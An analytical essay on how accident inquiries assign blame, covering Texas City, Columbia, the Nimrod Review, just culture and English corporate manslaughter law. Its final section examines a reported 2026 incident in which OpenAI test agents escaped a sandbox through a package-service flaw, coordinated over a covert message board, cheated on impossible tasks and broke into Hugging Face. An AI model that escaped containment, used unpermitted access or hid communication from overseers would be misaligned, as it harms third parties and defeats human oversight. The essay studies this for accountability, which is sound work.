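The principle fits the Texas City inquiries well. BP's investigators looked for "critical factors", which they defined as factors without which the accident would not have happened. Overfilling the tower clearly meets this definition. It is much harder to show that a budget cut six years earlier does, since nobody can prove that a better-funded refinery would have drained the tower in time. The CSB modelled its investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had looked for organisational causes as well as technical ones. The CSB's timeline of the refinery starts in the 1950s, when the plant's owner installed the original vent system.

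Changing only the period under investigation changes how the operators appear. An investigation of just the morning of the accident would show a crew departing from its instructions. The CSB also looked at five years of earlier start-ups and found that most had produced high liquid levels in the tower. The written procedures were out of date and did not deal with recurring problems, so operators had come to believe they could alter the procedures. Eight serious releases from the same stack had not been investigated.

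The study of manuals shows what investigators' instructions assume, but it did not compare teams using different manuals to investigate the same accident. The Herald accident demonstrates the effect more clearly, though on a small scale, because classic HFACS has no category for the ill-fitting ramp at Zeebrugge, while AcciMap does.

The principle also applies to investigators who look for causes high in the organisation. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, published a version of the argument that covers the models behind every method, including the systems models that Leveson and others favour. The CSB set out to find organisational causes and found them. This doesn't discredit the finding, because the search could have found none, and the training department had lost 20 people whichever method an investigator used.

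### Where investigators stop

Investigators can always trace a chain of causes further back, so each needs a stop rule, an often unstated criterion for when to stop asking why. Rasmussen observed that people tend to stop when they reach something familiar that explains the accident reasonably well and that they know how to cure. An operator's mistake often meets these criteria because it is a familiar kind of event, it happens close to the accident, and the organisation can quickly retrain or dismiss the operator.

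The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made the best-known criticism of investigations that blame only the part and person closest to the failure. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing about a minute after launch, and hot gas melted the damaged area during re-entry. The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. In a passage that the US Chemical Safety Board quotes at length, it wrote that many investigators find the broken part, then the person most closely connected with it, and recommend repairing the part and replacing or retraining the person. The board warned that this leads everyone to believe the problem is solved.

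The board's list of people at whom investigators wrongly stop includes "the manager who made bad decisions" as well as the engineer, the operator and the supervisor. An investigator can therefore go higher up the hierarchy and still stop too soon. Dekker (2017), a safety researcher, similarly treats "managerial deficiencies" as another label for human error if an investigation ends there. An investigator who used it as a starting point would go on to ask what in the managers' work produced the deficiencies.

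Many hospitals carry out a root-cause analysis after a patient comes to serious harm, and patient-safety specialists rank the resulting remedies by strength. A strong remedy, such as a connector that cannot fit the wrong tube, changes equipment or surroundings so that safety no longer depends on memory or care. A weak one, such as training or a new policy, relies on people to do better. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in Victoria, Australia, and classed 8 per cent as strong and 48 per cent as weak. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 analyses at an American academic hospital and found that training was the most common remedy, at about a fifth of the total.

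These counts show that investigators often recommend easy remedies, not necessarily that they stop at easy causes. A team may trace an error to understaffing and still recommend a training course because it has money for courses but not for more nurses. The effect on responsibility is similar either way, because the course is aimed at front-line staff.

At Texas City, BP dismissed six workers, a quick remedy for operator error. In May 2007, more than two years after the explosion, three of the four managers in the top tier still worked for BP, and the fourth, Hoffman, had resigned, according to The Washington Times (2007). The remedy at the highest level has taken longest. When the CSB (2025) reviewed the 26 recommendations it had made after the disaster, only one, addressed to OSHA, was still open. A single case proves little, but it suggests why an investigator who wants visible results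 might prefer to stop at a lower level.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Investigators always know the outcome of the events they examine. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while those who had read that the British won put it at well over half. People also rated each of the other outcomes as more likely when told, falsely, that it had happened. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they could not fully do so.

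This is hindsight bias, which affects how predictable an event seems. Outcome bias instead affects how good a decision seems, and it can appear even when people are told the odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Some students read that the patient lived and others that he died. They had the same information about the surgeon's reasons, but they rated his decision as better when the patient lived. The students whom the researchers asked said that the outcome should not affect such ratings.

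An investigator with 30,000 documents is in a different position from a student reading a paragraph, and documents written before the event give some protection against hindsight bias. But they can also strengthen it, because anyone who knows that a tower overflowed will notice the memo about towers and pass over the hundred memos about other hazards that came to nothing. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who list hindsight among the biases that affect safety management, add that people tend to explain an accident to fit the theory of safety they already had.

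### Which explanations fit Texas City

Hindsight probably made each team harsher towards whichever people it was examining. But it cannot by itself explain why the four teams blamed different levels, because all of them knew that 15 people had died.

An investigation's mandate explains much more of the disagreement. BP investigated itself twice in two years. It asked the first team to explain the accident, and that team concentrated on the start-up crew, while the second team, asked to judge managers, concluded that four should be dismissed. The second team also agreed with the dismissal of the six workers. It wrote that the unit's staff had made mistakes "at the root of the explosion", while management was "ultimately responsible" for priorities and resources. By separating cause from accountability in this way, a company can reach a verdict on each and publish only the one about cause.

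The comparison is imperfect because the evidence and the pressure on BP had both grown in the meantime. By October 2006 the CSB had concluded that BP knew about safety lapses at the refinery years before the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The interests of whoever commissioned the work may also have mattered. The campaign group Oil Change International reported in *BP Explosion Report 'Toned Down'* (2007) that Wilhelm Bonse-Geuking, the BP executive who led the accountability review, admitted in sworn testimony that his final draft had been toned down.

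Method matters next most, although its influence is hard to separate from the mandate's because the people who set an inquiry's terms often choose its method too. BP's definition of a critical factor favoured events close to the explosion, while the CSB's use of the Columbia model favoured earlier causes higher in the organisation. The idea that investigators stop early, at a fault that can be fixed, describes BP's interim report well but the CSB's poorly. The reliability studies matter least here, though they are a reason to distrust any inquiry whose main conclusion depends on whether a lapse is classified as supervisory.

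### Is a finding against top management only hindsight?

BP's accountability team anticipated this objection. It wrote that "it is not simply hindsight" to suggest Manzoni should have done more about the risks long before the disaster. People with hindsight bias would say the same, so the claim needs a test that does not rely on anyone's sense of what was obvious.

One test uses only what people had written before 23 March 2005. The CSB found an internal study from October 2002, which had reached BP's group managers, stating that the poor condition of the refinery's equipment was "clearly linked" to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. Three major accidents followed in 2004, and people died. The refinery listed "Texas City kills someone" among its key risks for 2005. Executives nevertheless told it to cut its capital spending for that year by another 25 per cent.

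BP's executives were wrong to keep using injury rates as their main measure of safety, even judged only by what the company had been told before the explosion. British safety inspectors had investigated a series of accidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, and had told the company that injury rates were an unreliable guide to the risk of a major accident. This weakens the strongest defence of BP's leaders, which is that they also had reassuring evidence, because that evidence was the very low injury rate at the refinery where the explosion happened.

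A second test is to look at places where the disaster did not happen. The Baker panel examined four other refineries under the same leaders and found signs of complacency about serious risks at all four. Those refineries had not suffered the explosion, so the panel can't have judged them by it. The test was not blind, since the panel was set up only because of Texas City, but its findings counter the suspicion that the leaders' failings are visible only in hindsight.

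The other refineries also limit the case against BP's leadership. If five refineries had similar weaknesses and one blew up, those weaknesses made a disaster more likely but did not make this one predictable. The evidence supports the finding that BP's executives and directors ran a risk they had been warned about and did not examine properly, but not the stronger claim that they should have seen the explosion coming. Outcome bias can lead readers to accept the stronger claim as well, particularly when they have just learned how many people died.

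Findings against individual managers are more exposed to the bias than findings against the company's leadership as a group, because they depend on what one person knew and could have changed. The case of Parus, the refinery manager, is hard to judge. After a fatal accident in September 2004, he commissioned a survey of his workforce because he wanted the "brutal facts", according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. The results arrived in January 2005, and workers had ranked making money as management's first priority and people as its last. Two months later the survey was evidence that he had known of the problem, but that evidence existed only because he had asked.

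## Should a post-mortem name individuals?

The main argument against naming people in post-mortems is that it can deter other managers from looking for problems. A manager at another refinery might conclude from Don Parus's experience at Texas City that it is safer not to survey staff as he did. The main argument in favour is that when investigators name nobody, they attribute senior people's decisions to "the system".

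Naming a decision-maker in an inquiry can mean identifying the person's post, publishing their name, or declaring that they deserve blame. Many of the arguments against blaming people do not apply to identifying their posts.

### The case against naming

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators must not publish the names of the people involved. They may release witness statements and cockpit recordings only if an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. These rules do not give anyone immunity, so a pilot who talks frankly to investigators can still be prosecuted on evidence gathered separately.

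Software companies have a less formal version, the blameless post-mortem, in which reviewers assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew and look for faults in the system. John Allspaw, an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, made the idea popular in a 2012 blog post. InfoQ's *Blameless Post-Mortems* (2014) quotes him as wanting to view mistakes "with a perspective of learning".

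Allspaw describes a vicious circle, which a reader's summary, *Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway*, sets out. When managers punish or shame an engineer who contributed to a failure, other engineers trust them less and stop describing what they do and see. The managers then know less about how people really work, so latent conditions stay in place and errors become more likely.

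A blameless post-mortem can still name individuals. At Etsy, engineers who made a mistake gave a detailed account of what they did, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, some identified themselves in emails to the whole company so that colleagues could avoid the same mistake.

Google's reliability engineers follow a similar rule. *Postmortem Culture* says that a blameless post-mortem assumes everyone "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". It argues that a company can't "fix" people but can fix the systems that left them badly informed. It describes an engineer whose software release took down a critical service for four minutes. Colleagues awarded him two bonuses for reversing the release immediately.

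Assuming good intentions is a sensible way to start a conversation with an engineer, but it is a poor basis for an inquiry's conclusions, because an investigator who assumes everyone acted in good faith cannot find out whether anyone acted in bad faith.

#### Does it make people report more?

Google's engineers claim that their post-mortem culture has led to fewer outages, but they give no figures. Even if outages fell, post-mortems may not be the reason, since a company that takes them seriously probably does other things to improve reliability too.

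Better evidence comes from Danish air traffic control. A 2001 law required controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment for what they reported, and kept the reports confidential. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase is too large to dismiss, but because the law introduced all three measures together, we can't tell how much of it was due to immunity alone.

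The number of errors reported is an unreliable measure of the number made. In the 1990s, the psychologist Amy Edmondson found that hospital units whose nurses rated their managers highly recorded more medication errors, apparently because the nurses were more willing to admit them.

This evidence concerns controllers and nurses, and it may not apply to executives. An operator's slip often leaves no trace except the operator's own account, so an investigator who frightens the operator may learn nothing. A budget decision usually leaves memoranda, minutes and spreadsheets, so an inquiry into it depends less on what the executives admit. Fear can still make executives write less down, as the Parus case suggests.

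### The case for naming

People harmed by a failure often see an inquiry that names no one as unfinished. In June 2026 a review of maternity care in Nottingham led some affected families to demand a statutory inquiry with power to compel testimony. New Statesman (2026) quotes Jack Hawkins, one of the parents, as saying there had still been no accountability for people who, the families say, "lied and covered up 10 years ago". A blameless review would not satisfy this demand, however many improvements it recommended. Whether or not the families are right, someone has to examine their allegation as one about particular people.

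An organisation can also learn from naming individuals. If an inquiry reports that a particular officer chose a savings target and did not assess its effects, the next person in that post knows what to do differently.

#### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. An RAF board of inquiry found that escaping fuel had probably touched a hot duct. The defence secretary then asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine how the ministry had judged the aircraft safe. Unlike an Annex 13 investigator, he had an explicit mandate to assess "where responsibility lies for any failures", according to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*.

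The dangerous duct dated from about 1969, and later modifications had made the design worse. The best chance to discover this was the Nimrod safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, which was supposed to identify every serious hazard and show how engineers had dealt with it. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the summary republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He criticised three organisations and named ten people.

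| Organisation | People named | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, logistics | The first two Chiefs of Defence Logistics | Drove through large savings without properly considering safety |
| Ministry of Defence, Nimrod project team | Team leader, head of air vehicle, safety manager | Did not check the contractor's work; classed the fire risk as tolerable |
| BAE Systems, the contractor | Chief airworthiness engineer, task leader, flight systems manager | Left 40 per cent of hazards open and misled the customer about it |
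| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Task manager, technical assurance manager | Approved the work without reading the contractor's reports |

Haddon-Cave named individuals only if their conduct had fallen "well below" what one could reasonably have expected at the time, given their rank, role and responsibilities. Naming them also had to be "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest".

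*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* (2009), Haddon-Cave's chapter on organisational causes, shows how he applied these criteria to the most senior officers. General Sir Sam Cowan became the first Chief of Defence Logistics in 1999 and set his organisation the goal of cutting the cost of its output by 20 per cent in five years. Asked where the figure came from, he replied, "It comes entirely from me," and said it could have been 15 or 25 per cent. He had not assessed the overall risk because he expected staff to assess each measure separately. Haddon-Cave rejected this defence because the combined effect of the measures was foreseeable. By mid-2002 the organisation had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives.

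Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger succeeded Cowan in September 2002, when only 5.6 of the target's 20 percentage points had been achieved. British forces were already in Afghanistan and would soon invade Iraq. Pledger admitted he had "no idea" whether the target was achievable, but felt he should "salute smartly and get on with it". Haddon-Cave accepted that Pledger had inherited a mess, but criticised him for speeding up the cuts without asking whether the timetable still made sense.

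Both men spoke frankly to a review that later named them, so the prospect of criticism does not always silence witnesses. But the two men may not have expected such severe findings, and officers in later inquiries know what happened to them.

Haddon-Cave did not criticise the officers between the project team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, and the Chief of Defence Logistics. The officer who had delegated airworthiness authority to Baber oversaw about 25 project teams, so he could not supervise each one closely. Baber's immediate managers were not engineers until 2005, and his team had done well in audits.

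#### Objections to the review

One objection is that Haddon-Cave dated the failures too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a critics' website, says that airworthiness began to decline with a 1987 policy and that he disregarded evidence of this when he chose 1998 as the start. His mandate went back to 1979. Another page on the site, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, adds that an earlier RAF chief engineer whom he praised held the post during three consecutive 28 per cent cuts to the airworthiness budget.

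The site is partisan, and earlier cuts would not excuse Cowan for failing to assess his own. But if the critics are right about the dates, the review blamed some people for a problem others had created, and praised one of those others. The critics say Baber had to commission a safety case because his predecessors had not, when he should have inherited one that had been continuously maintained. The review names him for doing the job badly but does not name his predecessors, who may not have done it at all.

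The list of names also includes no politicians. Ministers had announced a real-terms cut in defence spending and annual efficiency savings of 3 per cent, and Pledger said a meeting with them had left him in no doubt about what they expected. Haddon-Cave wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had assessed the impact of the government's defence review at the outset. He had criticised Cowan for the same omission, so he could reasonably have pursued that question further.

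A third objection is that naming people with little power can be unfair. The safety manager on the project team was relatively junior, and Haddon-Cave found that his superiors had inappropriately delegated the safety case to him without adequate supervision. The manager's mistakes belonged in the report, but it is less clear that his name did. Identifying him only by his job title would have told readers everything they needed to know to make changes. Omitting Cowan's name would not have kept him anonymous, because only one person at a time is Chief of Defence Logistics, and anyone can look up who it was.

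The review also lacked the safeguards of a trial. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington notes that it had no statutory powers and met on ministry premises with some seconded ministry staff, but thinks its independence is beyond doubt because it named incompetent people. An investigator who names people shows a willingness to offend them, but may still have named the wrong ones.

### Just culture and its tests

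Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces adopt a just culture, a policy that tolerates honest error but holds people to account for reckless conduct. James Reason and others developed it as an alternative both to punishing every mistake and to punishing none. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason arranged the main tests roughly as follows:

1. Did the person intend to cause harm?
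2. Were they under the influence of drink or unauthorised drugs?
3. Did they knowingly break a rule that was available, workable and correct?
4. Would a peer with similar training and experience have done the same in the circumstances?
5. Have they made similar errors before?

The fourth question, called the substitution test, is whether most peers would have done the same. If so, blaming the individual will achieve little, because a replacement would probably repeat the error. The engineer and lawyer David Marx developed a version of just culture that is widely used in healthcare. Under his approach, managers should console someone who made a simple error, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

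These tests work well for a slip. Suppose a nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials. She meant no harm and did not knowingly break a rule. An investigator can ask other nurses whether they have confused the same vials, and if several have, the hospital should change the labels.

#### Do the tests work for a budget or a schedule?

A manager cuts a budget deliberately, usually after discussion, and the harm may appear years later, after many other people have made their own decisions. The first two tests will almost always clear the manager.

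The third test often clears the manager too, because few rules govern such decisions. Britain's military safety rules did not require an impact assessment for organisational changes until 2006. Civil nuclear sites had faced a similar requirement since April 2000, so the idea already existed, but Cowan broke no formal rule. Haddon-Cave held that common sense and responsible leadership required an assessment anyway.

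A more serious problem is that the substitution test could excuse a senior officer for a fault the whole senior rank shares, which would make normalisation of deviance a defence. Few people in a large organisation hold a post comparable to chief of logistics, and they tend to face the same incentives. Haddon-Cave described ambitious officers on two-year tours who saw delivering savings as the route to promotion. Many of them would probably have pursued the target as Pledger did, and on a strict reading the test would then excuse him.

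Haddon-Cave effectively used two standards. He excused Baber's superiors for letting him serve as both team leader and project engineer, partly because this was standard practice. When he criticised Cowan and Pledger, he asked what a good leader should have done. The difference is defensible because people at the top set standard practice, which people in the middle mostly inherit, but he did not state it as a rule.

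Another difficulty is that recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk, so a manager who avoids finding out about the risk looks less culpable than one who asks and then makes a poor decision. Parus would have looked less culpable under this test if he had never commissioned his survey. A just culture therefore needs to give managers a duty to inquire.

With that duty added, the tests can work for decisions about budgets and schedules. An investigator can ask whether the manager found out how the decision would affect safety, consulted people able to judge it, recorded who accepted the risk, and reviewed the decision when circumstances changed. Cowan did not assess the overall effect, and Pledger did not reconsider the timetable when a second war approached. Neither finding depends on the fire that followed. A manager who did all this and still made the wrong decision should be treated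 like the nurse with the wrong vial.

### How British law handles the question

Criminal courts have faced the same choice between individuals and the system. After the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster, prosecutors charged the ferry's owners, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. In October 1990 Mr Justice Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior of the seven.

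The judge had already ruled that a company could, in principle, commit manslaughter. But under English law, prosecutors had to prove that at least one person senior enough to embody the company, its "directing mind", was individually guilty. They could not combine several directors' carelessness to establish the offence. Sheen's finding that everyone in management shared the fault therefore did little to help them, because it did not establish that any one manager had committed the crime.

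The case against the managers also failed a version of the substitution test. Turner found no evidence that reasonably prudent people in their posts would have recognised an obvious and serious risk that the ship would sail with its doors open. The managers' failure to worry about open doors looked normal if nobody else in the industry worried about them.

The doctrine made small companies easier to convict than large ones, where directors rarely make the operational decisions. In 1994 a jury convicted OLL Ltd, which ran an outdoor activity centre, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The managing director was so closely involved in running the business that he was plainly the company's directing mind. Former instructors had warned him in writing about safety, and he went to prison.

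The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 replaced the doctrine that required prosecutors to find one guilty director before they could convict a company of manslaughter. An organisation is now guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of a duty of care. The way senior management ran those activities must be a substantial element in the breach. Jurors can consider the conduct of several managers together, and whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure.

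The Act applies only to organisations. A court can fine a company and order it to publicise its conviction, but to convict a manager, prosecutors must still prove ordinary manslaughter or a safety offence against that person. Dennis Thompson's objection to holding only the organisation responsible therefore still applies. The Act also exempts military operations and public authorities' policy decisions about allocating resources, so a savings target like Cowan's might well fall outside it.

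### What to do about a manager who ignored a warning

In July 1998 an RAF team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its historical level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. At a meeting that September, officials dismissed such concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought they should have taken the warning more seriously, but even he does not name them in his account of the episode.

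A blameless reviewer would ask why the people who received the warning took it for gossip, and what evidence would have persuaded them. The remedy might be a rule requiring someone with the authority to reduce flying to answer every such report in writing. The reviewer would identify the posts involved, since the rule has to apply to particular posts, but would not publish names or recommend discipline.

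An investigator following Haddon-Cave's criteria would establish who rejected the warning, what that person had read and what they could have done. The report should name them if their conduct fell well below the standard for their rank and readers could not understand the failure without knowing who was responsible. They should see the criticism and have a chance to answer it before publication.

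Under a just culture, the outcome for a manager depends on what they did with the warning. A manager who checked the staffing figures and wrongly judged them adequate made an honest error. One who knew the staffing levels were dangerous and carried on to protect a budget was reckless. A manager who never checked is the hardest case. The usual tests might treat this as carelessness, but dealing with warnings is part of a senior manager's job, so the organisation should treat a refusal to check as a failure of duty.

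Under the 2007 Act, a prosecutor would have to prove a death, a gross breach that caused it, and a substantial contribution from senior management. The ignored Nimrod warning came eight years before the fire and was about overstretch in general, not a hot duct beside a fuel tank. It would be useful evidence of what senior officers knew, but would not by itself connect any of them to the 14 deaths.

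## Which levels did the Hugging Face inquiries hold responsible at OpenAI?

During a test in July 2026, software from the AI developer OpenAI attacked another company without being told to. No one at OpenAI had decided on the attack, whereas General Cowan could tell the Nimrod Review that he had set the savings target himself. But in the weeks before the attack, people at OpenAI had decided whether to stop a test after an alarm and when to resume testing. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate reports on the incident in August, and California sued the company in November.

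### How the agents got out

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also builds agents, programs in which an AI model works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well it can hack. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, the agents' task is to break into practice targets using a specified flaw. The agents work in a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep them off the internet. During testing, OpenAI switches off some of the safeguards that its commercial products have, to measure the model's full ability.

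OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes what went wrong. The sandbox let agents get software packages from a shared internal service, which ran on JFrog's product Artifactory. On 8 July, agents used a flaw in this service to reach the internet. Many of them had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for ways to cheat. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold something useful. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into parts of its systems, partly with login credentials that others had left exposed online, and downloaded four private collections of code.

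About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a version with more safeguards.

### What people at OpenAI decided

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent that could not complete its task without the internet tried to get online by attacking the package service, but failed. From 12 May other agents began using the service as a message board to communicate with each other, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. OpenAI writes that at about that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. The company does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

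A training run that goes wrong can have lasting effects, because a model learns whatever earns it rewards. OpenAI later found that its models had been rewarded for using tools in unintended ways, and that they did this more often as training went on. The research model behind most of the July attack had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Its habits were therefore partly a latent condition, which people at OpenAI might have reduced by acting on what the team saw in May.

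On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

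In Reason's terms this looks like an active failure, and agents kept control of the service for another week. But one sentence is too little to judge the staff fairly. OpenAI does not say whether they knew that the agents had administrator rights, which responders seem to have discovered only on 5 July. The scanning may have looked like a normal part of a test of hacking skill. The word "advised" also suggests that someone else had the final say.

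Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service. Responders opened an incident the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, replaced it with a fresh copy, removed the login that many agents had shared, and blocked the flaw. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI does not explain why the information had not reached them. Reports of earlier sailings with open doors similarly never reached the master of the Herald of Free Enterprise.

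OpenAI's leaders dealt with an ordinary security breach by closing the hole and telling JFrog about it on 6 July. The Columbia board had warned investigators not to stop at this kind of repair. The agents had looked for a way out because their tasks were impossible and they had learned to persist, and the software patch changed neither of these causes.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July, but neither OpenAI nor METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, identifies the person who approved this. OpenAI writes that the work "resumed", and METR writes that OpenAI "gave approval". After the restart, researchers launched several large ExploitGym experiments with tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's outside report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

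Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. If a person stopped them, neither report names that person or gives their reason.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led staff to investigate further. On 20 July they found stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

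### Which levels appear in OpenAI's report

The table below assigns the causes in OpenAI's report to levels of authority. These assignments are an interpretation, because OpenAI did not sort the causes this way. "Silent" marks a level for which OpenAI gives no cause or does not identify who made the decisions.

| Level | Cause that OpenAI gives | What OpenAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents cheated, persisted with impossible tasks and cooperated through an unapproved channel, after training had rewarded similar behaviour | Little |
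| On-call staff and other front-line teams | A team saw forbidden activity in late May; on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run need not stop | What they knew, whom they told and who took the decision |
| Incident leaders | Did not know about the message board on 5 and 6 July, or see why it mattered | Why the finding of 27 June had not reached them |
| Research management | **Silent on who decided:** shared logins, reduced safeguards, little monitoring of research work, the restart on 7 July | Who approved each of these, and on what information |
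| Executives and board | **Silent:** no cause given | What they knew before 20 July |
| Outside suppliers | Unknown flaws in JFrog's software; apparently impossible tasks in ExploitGym; exposed credentials and flaws at Hugging Face | Whether OpenAI had checked the tasks before July |

The model gets by far the most detailed treatment, although it is not really a level of authority, because nobody can hold it accountable. OpenAI's report has one chapter of lessons for security and one for alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), but none for management.

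People must have made the decisions in the research management row, although OpenAI presents them as features of the environment. One decision was which work to monitor. OpenAI already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly when employees used the models for coding. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is generous because OpenAI is judging the revised monitoring by the incident that prompted the revision. Even so, whoever decided which work to monitor had more influence over the outcome than the person on call on 27 June.

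OpenAI also decided to test the models without the instructions it gives them in its products. In later experiments, using the product versions of the instructions and tools could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than a hundredth of its level without them. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, because the test could not have worked with them on. That reason does not obviously apply to an instruction to stay within bounds, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone considered keeping one.

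The impossible tasks could go in more than one row. In OpenAI's version of the test, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym was not meant to include impossible tasks, so the fault began with an outside supplier. But OpenAI chose to run those tasks with persistent models, some of which had budgets for several days' work. Similarly, JFrog's software had flaws that nobody knew about, but OpenAI had built a test environment in which a flaw in one supplier's software was enough to let agents out. OpenAI's report concludes that a company should never assume any single control is fully robust.

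The report mentions executives only as receiving regular updates after staff had discovered the attack. An internal safety advisory group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board had a part in reviewing the investigation and the remedies. OpenAI does not say whether either had heard about the events of May, June or early July. Because OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons, the empty row does not show whether anyone was at fault. Reading it as a verdict would repeat the mistake of thinking that the Agranat Commission had cleared Israel's ministers of political responsibility.

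### What the promised changes suggest about the old arrangements

OpenAI promises to clarify who may stop an activity, isolate a system, warn outsiders or approve a restart. It also plans to define which warning signs staff must escalate and which teams must take part in the response. These promises are indirect evidence that such responsibilities were unclear before, since a company has little reason to clarify what is already clear.

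Some of the new rules closely match particular events. On 27 June the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. For the most severe monitoring alerts, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the people who want to continue have to justify doing so. If a rule like this had covered the June alert, the run should have stopped, because responders had already established that the alarm was real.

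OpenAI also writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents, and that the new protocol will bring in specialists in both. This suggests that the responders in early July had no reliable way to ask the people who study models what a message board might mean. OpenAI is making explicit who can approve a restart, which suggests that nobody clearly owned the decision of 7 July, or that its owner did not have to consult anyone.

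The company is also building tools to halt a type of test everywhere at once. It seems to have needed such tools, because staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but found and shut down another version on 29 July.

Remedies are limited evidence of what went wrong. OpenAI already had an incident response plan and describes the changes as additions to it, which suggests that authority was vague rather than absent. A company under public criticism may also promise more than the failure required. A copy of the plan in force on 27 June would be much better evidence, but OpenAI did not include one.

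People who do not know whether they may stop an expensive experiment tend to let it run. If authority really was vague, more of the responsibility moves from the on-call staff to whoever designed the response process, probably a senior manager, because that person created the uncertainty. OpenAI never draws this conclusion, although its remedies make little sense without it.

Some evidence about how the new arrangements have worked comes from allegations in California's lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The state says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, faster detection did not lead to a fast decision.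 OpenAI had written in August that it was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answered an alert.

#### The separate review of OpenAI's processes

In August OpenAI announced that it was also reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This review might supply the missing findings about management, but OpenAI gave no date for finishing it and did not promise to publish it.

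In November OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, listed steps the company had taken since the attack, including the two August reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising misbehaving agents (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He did not mention any findings about staff or managers. It is unclear whether OpenAI has completed the review.

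### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It invited them back twice and provided more data. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

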